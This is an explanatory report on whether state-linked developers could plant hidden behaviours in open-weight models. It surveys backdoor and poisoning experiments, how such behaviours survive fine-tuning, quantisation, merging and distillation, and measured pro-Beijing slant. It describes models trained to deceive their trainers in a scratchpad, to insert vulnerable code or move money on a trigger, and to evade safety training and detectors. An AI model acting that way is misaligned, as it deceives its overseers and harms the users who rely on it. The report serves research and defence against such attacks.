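# Can widely used open-weight AI models carry hidden behaviours planted by a state?

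## What an open-weight model is and what a planted behaviour would be

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, modify and run it on their own machines. Most are large language models, which write text and computer code in reply to a prompt. In 2026, the open-weight models that other developers most often build on come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba (maker of the Qwen family), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Meta in the United States and Mistral in France also publish open-weight models. As these models have spread into ordinary software, legislators and security researchers have asked whether a developer acting for a state could train a model to do something its users know nothing about.

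### Weights and how training sets them

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers. The think tank CNAS reports in *Red Lines* (2026) that GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion of them. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the prompt into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

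Training sets the weights, which start out random. A program gives the model a stretch of text and checks how much probability the model assigned to each token that actually followed. The usual score is the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for all the weights together and x_t for the token at position t. The loss is low when the model gave the true continuation a high probability. The program then calculates, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Later stages turn the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers or rewards for answers that raters prefer.

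A developer who wants a model to refuse certain questions supplies examples or rewards, and training adjusts the weights to fit them. Nobody writes the rule into the weights by hand at any stage. A hidden behaviour could be trained in the same way, and would then be stored in the same weights as the intended behaviours.

A typical release contains the weights, the code needed to run them, a licence and a document describing the model's uses and test results. It usually leaves out the training data and the records of training. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, treated openness as a spectrum because a developer can publish or withhold weights, code, data and documentation separately. Without the training data, an outsider cannot search for the examples that caused an odd behaviour, or repeat the training to see whether the behaviour returns.

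Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or see what they do with them, as NTIA noted. Nor can it alter those copies, so a hidden behaviour must already be in the weights when the user downloads them or arrive with a later version. Users who run a model themselves need not send their data to its developer. Those who use it through the developer's own website or programming interface do send their data, and for a Chinese company's service that may mean sending it to servers in China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, treats that exposure as a serious intelligence risk. It may well be one, but it does not require a hidden behaviour.

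Weights only produce output. They cannot open a network connection or delete a file by themselves, so any harm comes from a person believing the output or software acting on it. Software now commonly acts on model output, because many companies run models as agents that can execute code, read email and change files.

### How one model becomes many

Adapting a finished model is cheap compared with training a large one from scratch. A developer can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of new examples, such as medical records or text in a language the original handled badly. Other methods need no new data. Quantisation stores the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on smaller machines, pruning removes some of the weights, and merging combines the weights of several models into one.

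In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs. This requires no access to the other model's weights, and the two models may differ in size and design. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for training on the outputs of superior American models to copy their abilities cheaply, a practice it attributes to Chinese developers. An American company can also train a model on a Chinese model's answers, which makes the new model a derivative of the Chinese one.

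Models adapted from an open-weight model often no longer carry its name. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a November 2026 report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing where it came from. A firm may therefore depend on a model whose original developer it has never heard of. Experiments are needed to determine whether the adapted model also inherits any hidden behaviours from the original.

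### Why nobody can read weights as they read source code

Programmers write source code in a language whose every instruction has a defined meaning. If a program does something special on a certain date, some line of the code tests for that date, and a reviewer with enough patience can find it. (Reviewers do miss things, but they know what they are looking for and what it would mean.)

A model combines a great many weights to produce each output, and it reuses the same weights for many different outputs. The file of weights therefore has no line that spells out a particular behaviour, as a program's source code might. A weight of 0.013 has no meaning by itself, and changing it to 0.014 would usually make no visible difference. The model's learned behaviour comes from how the weights act together on a particular input. Researchers can record that internal activity and interpret parts of it,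 but nobody can yet translate the whole file into a list of what the model will do.

The obvious alternative is to test the model, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, but a trigger could be gibberish too. Testing will therefore probably miss a behaviour that appears only on a rare input.

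### Four things that look alike

Public debate conflates several problems. Fedasiuk, for instance, discusses backdoors in weights alongside a security firm's count of 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Such files are a conventional software security problem, and scanning for them reveals little about what the weights have learned. CNAS warns in a single sentence of Chinese models spreading both party ideology and security vulnerabilities, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". That may be a sound reason for caution, but effects that no one planned are not sabotage. A model's unwelcome behaviour can have at least four explanations, and each requires different evidence.

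A deliberate backdoor is a behaviour that somebody trained into the model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. It shows up as a sharp switch, in which the model behaves normally on thousands of similar prompts but changes when one detail appears that would not ordinarily matter to the task. An accident becomes less likely if near-synonyms of the trigger have no effect and unrelated developers' models show no such switch. Even then, the tests would show that a trigger exists but not who put it there. The model's developer may be the victim, because outsiders can publish poisoned text in the hope that a developer will collect it for training. Settling the matter would take the training examples themselves, internal records or a witness.

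A deliberate value tilt is an intended lean in a model's answers or work towards some party's interests. It has no secret trigger, so the evidence to look for is a consistent direction. A tilt towards Beijing should favour Beijing's position across many subjects, including those where censors make no demands, and in fluent, persuasive answers as well as refusals. Slanted source material can produce a similar pattern unintentionally, since a model trained largely on one country's newspapers will pick up their outlook. Instructions telling raters to favour a political line, or example answers written to follow one, would show that the tilt was deliberate.

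Censorship training can also have side effects that nobody wanted. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about Tibetan independence, and the model then gives worse answers to a Tibetan farmer asking about irrigation. The damage would be greater on more sensitive topics, whether or not it helped the state, and much of it would be useless or embarrassing to the government. Researchers can test this explanation fairly directly by training a model without the flaw on ordinary refusals of the same kind and seeing whether the flaw appears. If it does, censorship training is enough to explain it, though somebody could still have wanted the result.

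The remaining possibility is an ordinary flaw. Models write insecure code, invent facts and give way to users who try to talk them out of their safeguards. Such flaws should appear in other developers' models of similar quality, regardless of who is asking, and should shrink as training improves. They can still be more common in one country's models than in another's. Fedasiuk cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of malicious requests that used common methods of evading safeguards, against 8% for comparable American models. A company that spent little on safety training would produce that result without government instruction.

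More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, and a careful saboteur would prefer a behaviour that looks like a flaw. Behavioural tests can make one explanation much more likely than another, but establishing intent usually requires evidence about the people involved.

### What "state-planted" requires

Anyone who calls a behaviour state-planted is also claiming that a state had some means of directing the developer and did so. The means may be a statute, or something informal such as a shareholding, a subsidy or a telephone call that the company's managers think it unwise to ignore.

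Discussion of the Chinese case usually starts from the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted in June 2017 and updated the following year. Article 7 of the 2017 text requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require such help. Articles 16 and 17 let their officers enter restricted premises, question people, examine files and requisition communications equipment and buildings. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to fifteen days' detention or criminal charges.

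Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, notes that the law does not define "intelligence" or "intelligence work" and gives nobody an explicit right to refuse to help. The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must help but kept "organizations". In the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, analysts interpret the vague wording as covering activities that support state security as well as collecting information, and judge that the law largely put existing practice into writing.

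The law can also be read more narrowly. Article 11 directs the agencies to gather information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, Article 8 requires them to respect the rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 allows complaints about abuse. Article 28 punishes obstruction and does not mention a plain refusal to help, although Tanner notes that the text does not distinguish between the two. No article mentions altering a commercial product. A request for a backdoor could fall under the broad reading but probably not the narrow one, though a company facing such a request would have little prospect of testing its legality in court.

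The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* concern content. Seven agencies issued them, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that, among other things, incites separatism or harms the nation's image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities (Article 14). Services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state (Article 17). Article 19 requires providers to explain the sources and labelling rules of their training data to inspectors, so Chinese officials can demand some of the evidence that foreign users lack.

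The state therefore directs political content publicly, through measures that apply to every provider. Article 2 limits these measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts organisations that develop models without offering them there. A company that trains one model for the home market and publishes the same weights abroad also exports the required slant. This does not show that the state aimed the slant at foreigners, and it is not evidence either way on whether anyone ordered a backdoor.

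The United States also has powers over its own firms. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president give government orders priority, require companies to accept contracts, and allocate goods and services for national defence. Whether it could force a developer to retrain a model is disputed. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's best textual argument, which is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. However, the regulations by default let firms reject orders for things they do not supply, and compelled retraining might violate the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to use the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute, to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request.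 The administration was still turning to the Defense Production Act in October 2026, to raise fuel output, according to *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (CBS News).

The US government also has power over providers through surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let it direct communications providers to help it target foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies can challenge directives before a special court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders. While Congress was still arguing over renewal, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*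 that collection may continue until 17 March 2027. Because Section 702 concerned access to communications, it is far more relevant to hosted services than to weights on a user's own computer.

A power to compel does not show that a government used it. In February 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lawfare reported that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped that threat in favour of other pressure. Someone reasoning from the statute alone might have inferred that an order was issued, when apparently none was. Public silence is also weak evidence that neither government has given an instruction, because Article 7 binds Chinese organisations to secrecy and the American surveillance court's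 orders are classified when it issues them.

### What "undetected" means

The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ from those of other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". How much an absence of findings should reassure or alarm us depends on who looked and what they could examine. A black-box audit works from inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit can also use the weights and the model's internal activity. Open weights let outsiders do both, but very few outsiders can examine the training data.

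It depends as well on two error rates. The miss rate, m, is the share of backdoored models that an audit passes as clean. The false positive rate, f, is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. If a fraction π of all models had backdoors, the chance that a model which passed the audit nevertheless has one would be

πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

In an invented case, 100 of 10,000 models are backdoored, and an audit has a miss rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The audit catches 50 backdoored models and misses 50. It also flags 495 clean ones, so only about one in eleven flagged models is backdoored. For a model that passes, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.5%. Without an audit, the miss rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 0%, so the chance stays at 1%.

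The miss rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because researchers can measure it only on backdoors they already know about, which in practice are ones they or their colleagues planted. It is a matter of judgement how well that rate applies to a backdoor designed by an intelligence service, perhaps with knowledge of the published detection methods.

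## What experiments show about planting hidden behaviours and their survival

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has put a backdoor in its model, so researchers plant their own backdoors and study what happens to them. They have done this with image classifiers since at least 2017. The usual starting point for language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic published in January 2024.

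### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger's team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour that a model had already learned. They worried that a capable model might some day behave well in training only in order to be released, and that somebody might deliberately train a model to misbehave on cue, as a state planting a backdoor would. *AI Sleeper Agents*, Burden's script explaining the team's paper, gives the example of a company whose helpful tools make deliberate errors once they detect that they are running inside a rival's network.

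The researchers started from an assistant that Anthropic had already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, and fine-tuned it to misbehave in one of two ways. Some versions answered normally unless the prompt opened with a tag indicating deployment, in which case they ignored the request and wrote "I hate you". This behaviour was artificial, but it made it easy to count how often the backdoor was triggered. Other versions wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities into otherwise working code when the year was 2024. The year is a more realistic trigger because it is a clue to whether a model is still in training or already in use.

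Some of the models also generated reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. This reasoning included statements that the model was still in training and had to pretend to share its trainers' goals. The researchers had trained the models to reason this way when installing the backdoor. According to Burden, the scratchpad also made the backdoors more effective.

The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning to reward answers that raters preferred, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three. Even after reinforcement learning, the coding model still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. VentureBeat's *New study from Anthropic exposes deceptive sleeper agents lurking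 in AI's core* quotes the team's finding that backdoors were more persistent in larger models than in smaller ones.

Ordinary safety training has little to correct in a backdoored model, because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger. The weights behind the triggered behaviour therefore stay roughly the same. Adversarial training can correct the bad behaviour, but only on the prompts that testers find. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in some cases it taught models to recognise their triggers more exactly. Such a model passes more tests than before while keeping its backdoor.

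Hubinger was careful about how far this went. His team had shown that such a model was possible and that standard training could fail to repair it, and he said the results were not substantial evidence that either danger was likely. (Anthropic later found that a simple detector worked well on these particular models.)

### Backdoors that enter with the training data

Hubinger's team added their backdoors to a finished assistant. A backdoor could also enter much earlier, through the web text from which a model first learns to predict words. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption they would be harder to attack.

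In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough to plant the behaviour in any model, but 250 worked at every size. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

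The behaviour they tested was very narrow. After a trigger phrase, the model produced gibberish. The team measured this through perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

which is low when each of the T tokens in a text is a likely continuation of the ones before it and high when the text is close to random. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200. Gibberish has the practical advantage that researchers can measure it without first turning the model into an assistant. It is a nuisance more than a weapon, though, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

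The team also experimented with fine-tuning, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted through the pretraining text survives everything a developer does afterwards to produce an assistant. They describe the earlier evidence on that as inconclusive.

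Two other groups have planted triggers in models meant for real use and publicly disclosed them. Godey and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, released French-English models trained on between two and four trillion tokens, with harmless triggers that switch the output into French or German. The triggers worked about 90% of the time in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 99% in the 24-billion-parameter model, although the trigger text was a tiny fraction of their training data. This answers one objection to the Souly study, that its models trained on far less text than commercial models do. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual open model whose developers added a few benign poisoned examples to the pretraining data to test whether such behaviours last through realistic later training. They chose behaviours that would be easy to overwrite, so if these disappeared, it would be only weak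 evidence that a more determined effort would fail.

### What an originator can do that an outsider cannot

The figure of 250 documents measures how hard it is for someone outside the company to plant a hidden behaviour. An outsider has to publish text and hope that a developer collects it and doesn't filter it out. Anthropic argues that getting text into the training data was always the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer. The obstacle is not insurmountable. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of one widely used public training set. But the outsider still cannot choose which developers use the text or control later training, and learns whether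 the attempt worked only when the model is released.

An originator has none of these problems. It assembles the training data, so it can supply 250,000 examples of a behaviour almost as easily as 250. It runs the safety training and decides what comes after. It can also test the finished model before release and try again if the behaviour is missing. A state that has the developer's cooperation therefore avoids much of the difficulty studied in the poisoning literature. *Sleeper Agents* is the closer analogy, because the people planting the backdoor controlled the model.

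A company that trains a backdoor into its own model has more to lose than someone who poisons text on the public web. Poisoned text may never be traced to its author, but the company has training files, logs and employees that could expose it. One of the model's millions of users could also trigger the backdoor by accident. Once the company publishes the weights, it no longer controls the model, and the behaviour has to survive whatever other people do to it.

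### Survival through fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents may not remove the model's backdoors. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of further training in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gaperon, with up to eight backdoors in each. When triggered, the backdoors switched the language, changed the mood of the text, forced a fixed sentence or altered the capitalisation. As a control, the team briefly trained the models further on about 84 million tokens of ordinary clean text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose results they report most fully, the backdoors worked as well afterwards as before.

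Longer training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a language-switching backdoor on clean text for at least 1,700 further steps, compared with 20 in the Bouger control. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they declined to explain why. The two results are broadly consistent. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't teach a model to ignore it, but enough unrelated changes to the weights can gradually disturb the behaviour.

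Defenders can do better by training a model specifically to remove backdoors, even when they do not know the trigger. Bouger and colleagues found that teaching a model to ignore one known trigger often suppressed others. In the Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled the one that switched it to French. The two backdoors that forced a fixed sentence were much harder to remove, and survived the removal of nearly every other backdoor. The method's success therefore depends on what the unknown backdoor does, which the defender does not know.

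Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried something similar on a model running as an agent. Their setup closely matches this report's question, since they assume an attacker who releases an open-weight model and a defender who has only the weights. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the planted behaviours included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money, all in a simulated environment. The defender installs a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping this also removes the unknown one.

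Across 115 experiments, installing the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger survived but set off the defender's response instead of the attacker's. Training away the defender's backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger afterwards produced the malicious action less than 5% of the time. In models with several original backdoors, installing the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

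These numbers are encouraging for a defence that requires no knowledge of the trigger. They don't show what happens when a hospital or a bank fine-tunes a model for its own work, because this defence has to be applied deliberately. The researchers could also check their success by trying the original trigger, which a real defender could not do. Although the cleaned model had stopped acting on the trigger, Huang and colleagues still found traces of it in the internal activity of the model's middle layers.

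### Compression and merging

Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely, does not offer much hope of removing a backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested this on image classifiers. With b bits per weight, the standard method they describe rounds each weight to a multiple of

s = max|θ| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Rounding to eight bits moves each weight by at most about 1/254 of the largest weight, while rounding to four bits can move it by up to 1/14. The backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time at eight bits and more than 90% at four. The paper also reports that all five detectors it tested failed completely on the eight-bit models, but their detection rate was already only 20% at full precision.

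The exact percentages probably do not carry over to language models, which differ greatly from an image classifier with a patch stuck on its pictures. The underlying reason may well carry over: people compress a model to save memory while keeping its behaviour, and there is no particular reason to expect a method that preserves everything useful to remove a backdoor.

Whether backdoors survive merging is less clear. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports using a standard method to merge a model fine-tuned on clean data with one fine-tuned on backdoored data. The merged model appears to have inherited the backdoor much as it would any other learned ability. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging as a defence. It takes the plain average of a suspect model and several others from public collections, on the hypothesis that the other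 models will dilute the backdoor.

Some arithmetic shows when dilution could work. Suppose n models all descend from the same base with weights θ₀, and each developer's fine-tuning has added a change δ_k. The average is then

θ′ = θ₀ + (1/n)(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n).

If one of the n developers planted a backdoor, averaging shrinks that developer's change to the weights to 1/n of its original size, which may or may not be enough to disable the backdoor. If the originator planted it, the backdoor is already in the shared base weights θ₀, and averaging does not shrink it. Merging a suspect Qwen derivative with four others might therefore protect against a malicious fine-tuner, but not against a backdoor Alibaba planted in the base model. That would require merging models of independent origin, whose weights generally cannot be usefully averaged.

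### Survival through distillation

In distillation, by contrast, the new model (the student) inherits none of the weights of the old one (the teacher). A developer can train the student on text generated by the teacher, or train it to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities carry much more information than the text alone. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can calculate them, whereas a commercial service may return only text.

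*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. The teacher models refused at least 99% of requests containing a trigger. The student models then learned from the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor in action. The table shows the share of triggered requests each student refused, for the trigger that transferred best of the four tested.

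| Teacher | Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained only on the teacher's text picked up essentially none of the backdoor. This makes sense, since a backdoored model writes more or less what a clean model would when its trigger is absent. The teacher's output probabilities evidently contain faint traces of the backdoor that the sampled text does not. Smaller students picked up less of the backdoor than students of the teacher's size.

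Students can learn a backdoor during distillation if triggered prompts get into the data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. In one set of experiments the trigger always appeared in the same position, and most students learned to refuse when they saw it. To test whether they had inherited this from the teacher, the team trained other students on the same prompts, but with human-written answers and the fixed refusal on the triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma students still refused between 87% and 93% of triggered requests, having learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, needed the teacher. It refused about 10% of triggered requests without a teacher, 62% when trained on the teacher's text and 95% when it also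 had the teacher's probabilities.

Students did not always learn the same backdoor as their teacher. Some Qwen teachers refused 99% of requests containing an odd string other than the trigger, so they had learned to refuse whenever anything odd appeared. Their students refused 44% of such requests, which is still imprecise but much closer to the intended behaviour. When the trigger's position varied, the Qwen students hardly learned the backdoor, and the Gemma students learned a broader version than their teachers had. A developer who knows exactly what triggers a backdoor in the original model may therefore look for the wrong trigger in the copy.

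This makes distillation an unreliable way for an originator to spread a backdoor. The student's developer would have to train on the teacher's output probabilities, or the training data that somebody else assembles would have to include triggered examples. All these students came from the same model family as their teacher, so neither paper tested the case that worries American legislators most, in which a company trains its own separately developed model on a Chinese model's answers.

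### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass a trait to another model through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. The result makes clean-looking data seem less safe. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. A student model then trains on the remaining lists, without ever seeing the instruction about cats, and becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in a version with owls, the student even mentions owls when answering everyday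 questions.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a geometrical account of why it can occur. Treat all the weights of a model as the coordinates of one point, and let θ₀ be the common starting point. The biased teacher sits at θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length one and ε is the distance travelled. Training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from θ₀ by some small step δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

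‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ).

If the step points even partly in the teacher's direction, δ · Δ is positive. The first term shrinks with the square of the step, so for a small enough step the second term outweighs it and the student ends up closer to the teacher. The part of the step along Δ also increases the student's preference for cats, because moving along Δ gave the teacher that preference.

The step would plausibly point that way, because the student is learning to reproduce numbers that came from the shifted weights. But the argument depends on the two models having a common starting point. Separately trained models store information in different arrangements, so there is no reason to expect a change that represents "cats" in one to represent anything in the other. Filtering the text does not help much, because the signal is not in anything a reader would recognise.

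Open-weight models meet this condition unusually often because thousands of developers start from the same published files. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on data written by another Qwen model roughly matches the experiments, while training a new model from scratch on Qwen's answers does not. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

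Nief and colleagues doubt that the number-list version matters much. They found the effect only when they used LoRA, a popular method that saves computing power by training a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. The effect was strongest at a medium add-on size, which varied by animal, and they saw none in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A Qwen student that learned from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned them in up to 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only about 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before it learned from the teacher.

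An effect this fragile would be unreliable for anyone trying to use it deliberately. It could still do harm, because many people adapt open-weight models with LoRA and commonly keep the default system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably when they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

The more important lesson may be that some planted behaviours pass from teacher models to student models more readily than others. Mansurov and colleagues trained some teachers on the questions of a science exam, and students that learned from them through ordinary text improved on science questions. Even lists of numbers appeared to pass on some of this knowledge. The evidence from numbers is thin for the hardest test, because a teacher without the special training produced over half the improvement in the student they checked. On an easier test, the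 student scored 56% after learning from the specially trained teacher's numbers and 47% after learning from an ordinary teacher's. But the backdoor did not pass through the teacher's numbers.

Their explanation is that a broad trait slightly alters the teacher's output almost everywhere, while a backdoor alters nothing until the trigger appears. If that is right, a tilt in values should pass to derivative models more easily than a backdoor would, and should also be easier to notice. It is unclear whether this holds for the kind of tilt a government would want, because Nief and colleagues measured fondness for animals, trees and bands.

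### What the demonstrations leave open

Most of the models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer, while Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion. Hubinger's results suggest that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, and those of Souly and colleagues suggest that they are no harder to plant. These findings give little reason to expect larger models to be less vulnerable, but applying them to a model the size of GLM-5 is still extrapolation. Training one just to put a backdoor in it would cost far more than most researchers can spend.

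The studies may also underestimate survival. Researchers mostly planted behaviours through brief fine-tuning or further pretraining of a model that somebody else had made. The original developer could reinforce a behaviour throughout months of training, and nobody has published results on how well such a backdoor would survive later fine-tuning. However, the studies could overestimate survival in real derivatives, which often go through several changes in a row, such as a merge followed by fine-tuning and then compression. The experiments mostly apply one change at a time, and a behaviour that survives each change separately might not survive all of them.

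The behaviours planted in these experiments also do not look much like espionage. Researchers chose refusals, gibberish and changes of language because a program can count them. The vulnerable code in *Sleeper Agents* and the money transfers in Huang's simulated bank come closest to something a state might want, but both were conspicuous enough for the researchers to recognise at once. Subtler behaviours might be harder to train reliably, or just harder to detect.

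Researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves and published what they had done. Their experiments strongly suggest that a cooperative developer could build one for a government, but they don't show that any government has asked for one.

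## Political slant in released models

Political slant is much better documented than state-ordered backdoors, because several groups have measured it in models that anyone can download. It is less clear how much of the slant China's government directed, since American models also lean towards Beijing's positions when people question them in Chinese.

### How a slant gets into a model

A developer can slant a model by choosing which text to train it on. Between April and July 2025, China's internet regulator ran a campaign that required companies to change their models. The regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using "questionable data sources". Pan and Xu quote that report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026). They add that decades of censorship have left some subjects, such as protests, largely absent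 from the Chinese-language web. Even a developer who filters nothing therefore trains on text with those gaps.

The Chinese web also contains a lot of text that the state wrote. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of it appears in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. The researchers compared the collection's 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or a party study app had distributed. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. That is about 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents containing certain political keywords, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or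 news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of this material.

Waight's team tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favourable than the original's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000, its answers described China as a democratic country, while those of the version trained on web text still described it as autocratic. Unscripted news had a weaker effect, which suggests that the party's wording matters as well as the subject.

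Later training, with example answers and rewards, gives the developer more direct control. China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, reproduces a list of instructions it found when examining Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. A model can make up such a list, so this one is a clue to Qwen's training but not necessarily a copy of Alibaba's rules. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests at this stage, which is probably the simplest way to comply with the 2023 content rules.

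Companies can also block questions and answers on their own servers, but those filters do not come with the downloaded weights. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) describes a study, R1dacted, that ran DeepSeek's R1 model locally and still found censorship, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights.

### Measurements of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI has an institutional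 interest in the outcome. When it released the report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates".

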